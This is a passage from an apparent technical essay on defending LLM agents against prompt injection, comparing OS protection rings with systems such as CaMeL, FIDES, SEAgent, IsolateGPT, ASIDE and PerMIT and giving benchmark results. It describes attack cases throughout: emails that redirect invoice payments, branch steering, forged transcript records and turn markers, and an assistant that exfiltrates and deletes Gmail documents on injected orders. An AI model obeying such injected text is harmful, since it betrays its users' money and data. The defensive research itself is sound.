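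Current models make such assumptions riskier. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review and contained no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

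Finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware is closer to breaking through a tool's interface than breaking into a network is. The security company Irregular tested models on this task. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this slightly older model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

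Against such a caller, the amount of code behind a gate matters as much as the number of requests it accepts. Cloudflare's sandbox relies on V8, a JavaScript engine that is much larger than OpenSSH's 900-line monitor and so has many more places for a flaw. How the gate responds to a bad request also matters. OpenSSH's monitor quits at the first one, so an attacker has little chance to probe it within a connection. By default, Progent explains the refusal and invites another attempt, which helps an honest model recover from a mistake but also helps a hostile one search for a weakness. A harness could allow for both kinds of model by ending the session after a few refused calls.

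## Tracking who influenced a tool call's arguments

Even a flawless payment routine with a narrow interface can pay a stranger if it takes an account number as an argument. Checking the caller does not help, because every tool call comes from the same model. If the harness assigns that model privilege level 3, it has to allow all of the model's payments or refuse them all, whether the account number came from the user or from an email. The harness needs to label each value with who influenced it, similar to how Multics calculated an effective ring for each address.

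### A level for each value

Suppose the office assistant's harness uses numbered levels and, as with rings, a higher number means less trust. The user's words and the company's supplier records have level 1, and the text of emails has level 3. A value that depends on several others takes the highest of their levels:

level(result) = max(level of each input)

The developer also sets the highest level that `pay_invoice` will accept for each argument. When the assistant acts on the stranger's email, the harness compares the two:

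| Argument | Source | Level | Highest level accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Email | 3 | 3 | Accepted |
| Amount | Email | 3 | 3 | Accepted, up to a limit the user has set |
| Account number | Email | 3 | 1 | Refused |

The harness refuses the call because the account number came from an email. It would also refuse a call based on a genuine invoice if the account number arrived that way. The label records who could have influenced a value but does not show whether the value is correct.

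The harness could look up the account in the supplier records instead. But the supplier's name, which selects the record, came from the email, so the rule gives max(1, 3) = 3 and the tool rejects the call again. To make the tool usable, the developer has to assign the result of this lookup level 1, because a stranger can only choose among accounts the company has already approved. Security researchers call this endorsement.

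Labels are harder to calculate for a tool call's arguments than for a Multics address, because a language model produces each call from its whole context and nobody can reliably determine which parts affected a given argument. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Once an ordinary agent has read one email, everything it writes has level 3, even an account number copied from the user's request.

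*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured how this assumption affects task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark. A simple GPT-4o agent ran under a policy that blocked consequential calls once the agent's context contained untrusted data. The policy stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20.0% of the Slack tasks, down from 93.3%. To be more useful, an agent has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses its actions.

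### One model to plan and one to read

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a way to do this called the dual-LLM (large language model) pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers are stored in variables with names such as `$email-summary-1`, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a third component, an ordinary program that replaces the name with the value when the tool runs.

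An injected instruction in an email can no longer add a tool call, but it can still affect what goes into a variable. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts an example that Google DeepMind researchers used to show this flaw. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but an attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. An injection can also change the content of a message instead of its recipient. In a case that Dongol analyzes, an injection makes the quarantined model quote the user's private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends.

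### How CaMeL checks a call

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., DeepMind, 2025) addresses this flaw with a system called CaMeL. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

Suppose the user writes, "Pay Acme the 1,200 I owe, using the account number in its latest email." The privileged model might produce this program from the request alone:

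```
email = read_email("latest from Acme")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
pay_invoice("Acme", 1200, account)
```

The interpreter runs it as follows:

1. It calls `read_email` and attaches tags to the result that record its source and who may read it.
2. It gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer in `account`. The answer inherits the email's tags.
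3. Before calling `pay_invoice`, it passes the arguments and their tags to a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

A policy for `pay_invoice` could require the account number to come from the user or the supplier records. Here the supplier and amount come from the user's request, but the account number comes from an email, so the policy denies the call. The harness can then ask the user to approve it.

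CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where "capabilities" refers to the tags. They differ from the capabilities that Hardy recommended, which grant access to whoever holds them. CaMeL's tags only describe a value, and the policy determines how the program may use it.

*CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, can make some of these checks before the program starts. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, rank sources in the order trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined model. As in the invoice example, a derived value takes the least trusted rank among its inputs. One of their rules is:

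AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the program", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount has an untrusted source. A model checker searches all the paths and either confirms that the plan obeys the rule or returns a path that breaks it. The privileged model can use that path to repair the plan. Rules that depend on actual values can only be checked when the program runs.

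### The cost of CaMeL's protection

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare AgentDojo results for GPT-4o. They ran the undefended agent themselves but took CaMeL's figures from its publication because they could not fully reproduce them.

| | No defense | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
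| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) later adapted CaMeL's released code to the full benchmark and found a greater loss of usefulness. The adapted code stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Stopping every attack on AgentDojo is weak evidence by itself that a defense works well. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also stopped every attack, using a model that removed suspicious text from tool results, and their agent still completed 74.1% of tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too easy. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on recognizing an attack.

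Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using two newer models. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without the policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them. But with GPT-5.2, adding the policies reduced the number of ordinary runs in which the agent completed its task from 32 of 48 to 18. In this test, the two-model design therefore provided most of the protection, and the policies accounted for much of the loss in task completion.

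This division depends on the attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so a fixed plan was enough to stop it. The stranger's invoice falls in the remaining third because the user's task already includes a payment.

Two of the five successful attacks got around even the fixed plan. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so the file's author could choose the tools.

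Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's tracking. One error made an untrusted value trusted when it was inserted into a longer piece of text. A subtler error occurs when a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the variable as secret, so a later step can reveal that the balance is high. An outsider cannot write such a program, because the privileged model writes it without seeing untrusted text, but the model could write one by mistake and leak data that the policies are supposed to protect. Garby and colleagues therefore built their own interpreter and used computer-checked proofs to show that its label tracking has no errors of this class.

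### Hiding only the untrusted parts

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed a system called FIDES. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop, so it does not need a complete program in advance. When a result comes back, FIDES hides only the parts that would make the model's context less trusted. The model might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body.

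Each label in FIDES has two parts. The integrity label records whether a value is trusted, and a combination of values is untrusted if any of them is. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read a value. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Unlike rings, these lists do not have to be nested, so they could describe the rights of two Tymshare customers.

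FIDES applies two main policies. An agent may take an action with serious consequences only if it decided to do so in a trusted context, and a tool may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Policies can also differ by argument. When the agent sends a message, for example, a policy can require the recipient to come from a trusted source but allow the text to come from a web search.

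Sometimes the planning model needs information from a hidden variable to choose its next step. It can reveal the whole variable, but this makes its context untrusted and restricts its later calls. It can instead query a quarantined model that must choose from a limited set of answers. For example, if an email may contain a meeting request, the planning model first has the quarantined model check for one and return yes or no. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. The label on the first answer records that it is a yes or no, and a policy can let the planning model act on it because an outsider can convey only one bit through that answer.

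Even a one-bit answer can matter a great deal, since a false "yes" to whether an invoice is genuine might release a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar limit in a design where a separate model examines each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. Text in a malicious file cannot give the agent new instructions, but it can still cause the separate model to classify the file as an invoice.

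Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with the simple agent, using GPT-4o for both. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. For the attack counts, the researchers left out cases that AgentDojo had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
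| Simple agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

With policies on, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the simple agent. The gap was 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that made better use of the variables. Costa and colleagues left the limited answers out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

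The test also gave FIDES an advantage that a real agent would not have. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of the fields that attackers will use, and if a developer wrongly marks one as trusted, the policies will not catch an attack through it. *APPA* (2026) makes labeling easier by letting developers label their tools gradually. Any check that passes with some labels missing would also pass with all of them, so an unlabeled tool can cause unnecessary refusals but does not weaken the checks.

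### Labeling tools instead of values

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which labels tools, agents and databases. A tool's labels record what it acts on (local data, external data or physical objects), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. They also record whether its results are trusted and whether they are private.

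While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows between them and their tools. Each rule describes a path through the graph and specifies whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. One rule denies any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. With suitable labels, this rule would stop the office assistant from calling `pay_invoice` after `read_email`.

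The rule would stop the payment even if the user had typed the account number, because it applies to the path and not to the source of each argument. In return, developers label each tool only once, and the same rules can cover several agents. In one attack demonstrated by Ji and colleagues, a web-search agent from an untrusted source sends a smart-lock agent a request to open the front door. The lock agent is an ordinary confused deputy, and the graph shows that the request came from the search agent.

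The graph also has to cover influence that lasts beyond one request. A malicious search result might contain an instruction to grant access to the user's location at the next request. SEAgent therefore clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each request. If a later request needs earlier information, SEAgent restores the relevant entries with the record of their origin.

Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent blocked every attack they tested and completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. But they measured protection on AgentDojo and another security benchmark, and usefulness on two different ones, so the usefulness results don't show how often the rules would refuse a legitimate AgentDojo task, such as paying a bill described in a file. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks it, so a developer who forgets a rule in SEAgent leaves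 a gap in protection.

Ji and colleagues also report an attack on CaMeL. A homeowner asks an assistant to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An injection in that message substitutes the attacker's ID, and CaMeL grants the attacker access. CaMeL's tags should be able to prevent this if a policy requires the ID to come from a trusted source. But that policy would also reject the daughter's real ID, which comes from the same message, so someone would have to confirm it.

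### Asking the user at the right moment

All these systems can ask the user to approve a call that fails a check. If they ask too often, people start approving requests without reading them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that researchers should count how often a secure agent has to interrupt its user, as well as how many tasks it completes.

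The agent Prudentia adds two features to FIDES. It shows the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can look for a plan that complies with them. It also lets the model ask the user to endorse a piece of data before reading it. Suppose a genuine email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. If the user endorses the email before the model reads it, the model can carry out the whole list without asking again. Otherwise, the user has to approve all ten calls.

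On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human involvement, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 interventions across all the tasks it completed and FIDES needed about 37, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve legitimate requests and reject malicious ones, but did not test this with real users. Endorsement makes that assumption more important, because one careless approval can authorize many actions. If the user endorses the stranger's email without checking the account number, the number becomes trusted, and `pay_invoice` will accept it. An approval request for the payment itself could at least display the number next to the one in the supplier records.

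In Garby and colleagues' design, the privileged model writes endorsements into the agent's program before any untrusted text can influence which data it endorses. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed the user's task in 36 of 48 ordinary banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies.

### When labels spread too far

Labels that can only become more restrictive tend to spread through an agent's work, which is called label creep. If a model reads one confidential file and writes a plan, the plan is labeled confidential too, and so is every message based on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

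In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent this. They simulated teams of agents working on tasks of up to 20 tool calls. An agent that received sensitive information kept the label and attached it to everything it sent. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that produced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

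Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer messages passed through intermediaries. The share of possible links that existed had a correlation of −0.96 with the loss of usefulness. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But in well-connected teams, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Even with the ideal arrangement for each task, labels spread along the links that the task required. The simulation did not run any language models, so it doesn't measure how many real tasks the labels would block.

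A more precise estimate of influence would reduce label creep. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a model's tool call, so the call can keep only their labels. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, it removed half the unnecessary labels and had a miss rate of 3.9%. A policy like the one in FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls in the test, but a test that small could easily miss a failure rate of several percent. An estimate also gives up the guarantee that made labels attractive, because an attacker can look for text whose influence the estimate misses.

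*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests relying on proof of origin instead. Software documentation with a valid digital signature could receive a less restrictive label than an anonymous web page. For invoices, a supplier could sign its account number, and the harness could check the signature with a key the company had obtained earlier. The signature would provide the proof the payment tool requires of who sent the number.

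*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the two-model design's complete ban on tools for the helper agent. The helper can use tools freely until it reads untrusted data, and from then on its label restricts the calls it can make. It still cannot complete a task that requires a forbidden flow. In a test that Garby and colleagues cite, this system completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with the policies off and eight with them on, compared with seven for CaMeL with policies on.

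### Plans that depend on untrusted text

Many of these failures occur because the user has asked the agent to act on what someone else wrote. Costa and colleagues classify a task as data-dependent if the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. By their count, such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office work and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

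A planner can handle some of these tasks by preparing for each possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model never sees the screen, so it writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A second model answers questions about the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

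These programs contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo. The method retained up to 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% with a single attempt. CaMeL's version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. An equivalent version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planning model the whole history at every step.

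An outsider cannot add a branch to such a program but may be able to influence which one it follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The researchers tried to stop these attacks by comparing the screen with the page's code and by having a second model check the first one's answers. Neither defense worked reliably without also blocking too many harmless actions.

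Labels can restrict this kind of influence when it is clear what each tool does. *SPA* (2026) gives every action inside a branch the label of the data that determined the branch. Suppose the office assistant's program pays a known supplier early if an email describes the invoice as urgent. The account number comes from the supplier records and has level 1, but the condition comes from an email and has level 3. The payment therefore has level max(1, 3) = 3, and a policy that requires level 1 blocks it. A click on a screen is harder to control, because the same action might close a notice or approve a transfer.

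### False information in a permitted place

The user can endorse untrusted data because the task requires it, and the data can still be false. The only successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, in two of 1,296 attacked runs, worked this way. Both runs involved the same task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

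The agent did what the user had asked. Its program had to endorse the file's contents to make any payment, and the interpreter tracked the labels correctly. With endorsement turned off, the agent blocked the attack but could not complete the legitimate task. The CaMeL paper reports the same case in its own tests and excludes it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. The agent could tell the false request from a genuine one only by comparing it with something the attacker could not change, such as a purchase order or the account number from last month's payment.

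## Tool results and the shared context of a language model

In Garby and colleagues' test, the false payment request reached the agent through a tool that correctly read a file and returned its contents. Gates check what goes into privileged code, but the danger here was in the tool's output. Rings don't check results because they assume that each trust level has its own memory and that a caller can trust the code it calls, but neither assumption holds for a language model.

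### Separate memory and trusted callees

In Multics, each ring had its own stack segment, which less trusted code could not read or write. The processor would not run code from a segment whose execute flag was off.

A language model's context has no such divisions. The developer's rules, the user's request, tool descriptions and strangers' emails form one sequence, and any part of it can affect the model's next output. This causes problems even without an attacker. For *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built an assistant whose apps all shared one context. A user told it about recent heart surgery while booking a doctor's appointment through a health app. When the user later asked for a flight to Paris, the assistant passed the medical details to a travel app whose description asked for any personal information on record.

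The second assumption is that the code behind the gate will cooperate with its caller. Schroeder and Saltzer write that a procedure "may assume the cooperation of procedures in lower-numbered rings". In Multics, for example, a caller relies on the called procedure to save the caller's stack pointer and restore it before returning. The caller loses no protection by doing so, because the called procedure has all the caller's rights and could disrupt it in other ways.

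Rings therefore do not suit two programs that distrust each other. *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, Schroeder's doctoral thesis (1972), addresses this case. In his example, a consulting firm sells the use of a program that predicts traffic, and a planning board wants to run it on confidential expressway plans. The firm wants to hide its data and methods from the board, and the board wants to hide its plans from the firm. If one program ran in a more trusted ring than the other, it could read everything the other had.

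Schroeder designed a processor that gives each program its own set of rights, without ranking the programs. The processor lets a called program use the arguments it receives and withdraws that access when the program returns. The firm's program can therefore influence the board's program only through the answers it calculates. Schroeder notes that the design does not ensure that those answers are correct.

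With a traffic forecast, this remaining influence is narrow. A wrong number might lead the board to put an expressway in the wrong place, but it cannot make the board's program open other files. A language model, however, receives tool results as text, which can make it call other tools.

### What comes back through the gate

The office assistant's `read_email` tool returns whatever strangers have written. Even if the tool's code is flawless, its result puts text from the least trusted party into the context the model uses to generate its next tool call. The logic of rings would still allow the model to trust the tool, because the tool is on the privileged side of the gate.

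Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with an assistant connected to Gmail and Google Drive. The assistant followed instructions in a malicious email to find a sensitive document on the drive, send it to the attacker, and delete both the original email and the one that carried the document.

Reading a stranger's email resembles an outward call between rings, which needs a temporary gate for the return. An ordinary harness has no such gate and appends the result to the context, whatever the result contains.

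A model has to read tool descriptions to choose a tool, so they can influence it before it calls anything. Another of Wu and colleagues' tests used two apps that were not malicious. The description of the first, a fiction-writing app, contained an instruction to treat every later request as a prompt for a story. The description of the second, an app for diagnosing symptoms, contained an instruction to be objective. When a user reported fatigue and persistent pain, the model combined the two instructions and answered with a mixture of fantasy and medical advice. A call gate doesn't have this problem because its table entry contains only values for the processor to compare.

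Error messages are a third route into the context. An operating system usually reports an error as a code, which the calling program interprets by its own rules. A failed tool call returns a sentence. Li and colleagues list this among the problems that operating systems have no ready defense against. If `pay_invoice` passed on a message from the recipient's bank, that message could contain a claim that the account had closed, along with a new account number. A harness's own messages can also steer the agent. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a permission monitor wrongly refused an action on a harmless file and returned a message saying that the agent could try another tool.

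Li and colleagues suggest typed errors, which the harness handles before the model receives anything, and a check whenever a tool's description changes. A typed error would protect `pay_invoice`, but it would omit details that might help the model recover from a genuine failure. Descriptions are harder to reduce to codes because they have to explain the tool to the model.

### A false time and a forged record

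Li and colleagues also tested how Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI treat returned and stored text. In one experiment, the agents' tasks depended on the date. One task was to renew a certificate, and another involved a change freeze, a period when nobody may release new software. A false date in a note did not change the agents' actions in any of 30 runs, because they ran the `date` command and got the true date. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs where the tool returned the true time, they used the correct date.

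The agents resisted the false note because the model checked the clock, though the harness did not require it to. An agent without a shell might have no second source for the time. Li and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the time and determine outside the model whether a deadline has passed.

When a user resumes a saved session, the harness rebuilds the context from a transcript on disk. In another experiment, the researchers added a forged record of a user message to this transcript. All three programs loaded it as a user message in each of their eight runs. The programs ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked a record's format but not its origin.

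Forging a record requires write access to the user's files, and the experiment showed only that the message entered the context, not that the model obeyed it. But two of the products let an agent rewrite its own transcript in bypass mode, so an injected instruction in one session could lead the agent to write a record that reappears in the next session with the user's authority. On x86, a caller cannot write to the record that the processor uses for a return.

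In all three products, text that an agent saved in a memory file reappeared in the model's context at the next session, and text in the user-level file appeared in every project. Deleting a memory file did not fully remove the text, because the transcript still contained a copy.

### Building levels into the model

If the context has no divisions, developers can try to train the model to respect some, as OpenAI did with its instruction hierarchy in 2024. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), models that reliably put the developer's instructions above the user's may still fail to favor the more privileged source when the conflicting instruction arrives in a tool's output, which is the case that matters most for agents. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) diagnoses such failures in reasoning models, and *RAISED* (2026) uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs,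 to make agents more resistant to injection.

A trained preference also depends on the model correctly identifying the source of each piece of text. Chat models usually do this using special markers that show where each turn begins. An outsider who writes the same marker into a document can make part of the document look like a new turn. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tests this attack on open-weight models and prevents it in the tokenizer, the program that converts text into the numbers a model reads. The fix removes the number reserved for the marker. For some models, telling the model to treat the user's message as data stopped plain injected instructions but not forged turns, which the tokenizer change did stop. Even when the markers are genuine, the model can follow an instruction inside a document.

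Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed how the model represents text. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. In ASIDE, the application marks each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees:

embedding of token x = E(x) in an instruction, or R·E(x) in data

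Here E(x) is the usual embedding and R is the fixed rotation. The application assigns the mark, so text in a document cannot change it.

The researchers then trained six models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. The table shows average attack success on four sets of injected instructions, both for these models and for models that had the same training but used markers and a prompt to separate instructions from data.

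| Test | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. On the first StruQ test, the rate for Qwen3 8B fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, while that for Llama 2 7B barely changed. The rotation itself had an effect, since ASIDE models followed injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave it the embeddings of instructions. But the remaining attacks succeeded even though a simple classifier could tell data from instructions perfectly at the model's first layer, which shows that a model can represent the difference and still follow instructions in the data. Each test was a single exchange, with no loop of tool calls.

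Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, borrow rings directly. Their application gives every token a ring number: 0 for the developer's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted content. These numbers then affect attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the others. The attention score between tokens i and j is:

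score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first term is the usual score, which compares two lists of d numbers that the model computes from the tokens. The second term, B, depends only on the tokens' rings. Before the final stage of training, B is a large negative number, −δ, when a token from ring 1 or 2 draws on one from ring 3, and zero otherwise. Because attention weights grow exponentially with the score, this multiplies the untrusted token's weight, relative to the others, by e^(−δ). If δ were 5, that relative weight would fall to under 1% of its usual value. A processor refuses a forbidden access outright, whereas this penalty only reduces the untrusted token's influence, and a high enough first term could restore it.

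Without a defense, injected instructions succeeded against Llama 3 8B in 17.2% to 32.5% of cases, depending on the test set. Zhang and colleagues report that their design reduced these rates to near zero, even under attacks optimized with full access to the model's weights, and kept the model's general usefulness about the same.

In the training examples of attacks, the injected instruction was in ring 3 and the rest of the document was in ring 2. A real application cannot divide an email this way unless it already knows which sentence is the attack. It would have to put the whole email in ring 3, and this stage of training contained no examples with useful information there. The model might therefore learn to ignore not only a stranger's instructions but also useful facts, such as the amount on a genuine invoice. The test sets also covered tasks such as classifying text and solving math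 problems, and did not include agents with tools.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot perfectly prevent injection if instructions and data share one embedding space without enforced separation. Changing the architecture might remove that condition, but more training alone does not. Low attack rates on a fixed test can also be misleading. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites studies in which adaptive attacks, designed against a particular defense, got past defenses of this kind.

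Levels inside the model are still worth having because they can stop many attacks with little loss of usefulness. Zverev and colleagues themselves suggest combining ASIDE with systems outside the model, such as CaMeL. But a harness should not rely on these levels alone when giving an agent a dangerous tool.

### A separate context for each app

Wu and colleagues' solution to the shared context was to divide it. In IsolateGPT, each app has its own copy of the language model, with its own context and memory, in a separate process. A central hub connects them:

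1. A planning model in the hub reads the user's request and chooses an app.
2. The hub starts that app and, with the user's permission, gives it the data it needs.
3. If the app needs help from another app, it asks the hub, which replies with the required formats for the request and the answer.
4. Ordinary code checks each message against its format, and the hub asks the user to approve the exchange.
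5. If the request was not part of the hub's own plan, the hub adds a warning.

This arrangement suits mutually suspicious programs better than rings do, because neither app has to trust the other. The agreed answer format also serves as a return gate. It works well for a date or number, which code can check, but some answers must be free text, and for those the user is the main safeguard.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a version with a shared context, using GPT-4 for both. An attack on IsolateGPT could succeed only if the user approved a request, so the last column gives the share of attacks that led to such a request. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2025) grouped the results by type in their conference slides.

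| Attack | Succeeded with a shared context | Reached a permission request in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over another app | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Stealing another app's data | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Stealing data held by the system | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 20.2% | 7.6% |

Each of those permission requests included a warning. The attack success rate would be zero if users refused every request and up to 7.6% if they approved them all. The researchers did not test what real users would do. In ordinary use, IsolateGPT was as accurate as the shared version on tasks that used apps, and it took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of requests.

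Isolation works best when apps have no reason to exchange anything. In one test, a malicious ride-hailing app contained instructions for the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare. The attack worked when the apps shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT, where the instructions affected only the malicious app's own copy of the model.

IsolateGPT's scope excludes attacks within a single app. If one app can both read and send email, a malicious message can still influence what the app sends, although IsolateGPT asks the user before any irreversible action. The hub's planner also reads the apps' descriptions, and Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted them.

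The stranger's invoice would also get through. `read_email` and `pay_invoice` would belong to different apps, so the email could not start a payment by itself. But the user has asked for payments based on emails, so the hub would treat the payment app's requests for account numbers from the email app as expected. The stranger's account number would be in the correct format, and the user would see a permission request without a warning.

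### A gate for stored memory

Separate contexts do not help when an app stores harmful text and reads it back later. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) places a gate between an agent and its long-term memory. Anything from a tool, a web page or a file starts out untrusted. Like CaMeL, PerMIT separates the model that acts from the one that reads untrusted text. The acting model receives only a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. The acting model needs approval at the gate to read the content or use it in a sensitive call. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction to the approver, who can be a person or another language model.

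Jiang and colleagues proved two properties and checked the proofs by computer. First, every argument of a sensitive tool call is either something the user typed or a value that someone approved for that tool. The second property concerns the model's behavior. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are two runs with the same starting conditions and user input but different untrusted memory, then:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

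DT is everything the gate displayed and the decisions, and Beh is everything the acting model did. Hidden text can therefore change the model's actions only by changing what the gate displays. ASIDE and the ring-numbered transformer offer no comparable guarantee, because they let the model read the untrusted text.

The proofs assume that stored records cannot change and that their labels correctly identify their source. The coding agents' transcripts met neither condition, so a harness would have to protect its files before it could rely on such a gate.

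The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which harmful text enters memory in one session and takes effect in a later one. The table compares PerMIT with an undefended agent that searches its memory for relevant passages. Usefulness is a score out of 100 that combines seven abilities and falls sharply if any one of them is weak.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | PerMIT, approving everything | PerMIT, model decides | Usefulness, no defense | Usefulness, model decides |
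|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 99 | 79 |

For Kimi K2.5, the structure prevented most attacks even when the gate approved every request. Three of the models became more useful with PerMIT, perhaps partly because it searches memory differently. Every attack rate is a multiple of five percent, so Jiang and colleagues probably ran few attacks on each configuration. They also have not tested text designed to deceive the model at the gate, which is where an attacker would now concentrate.

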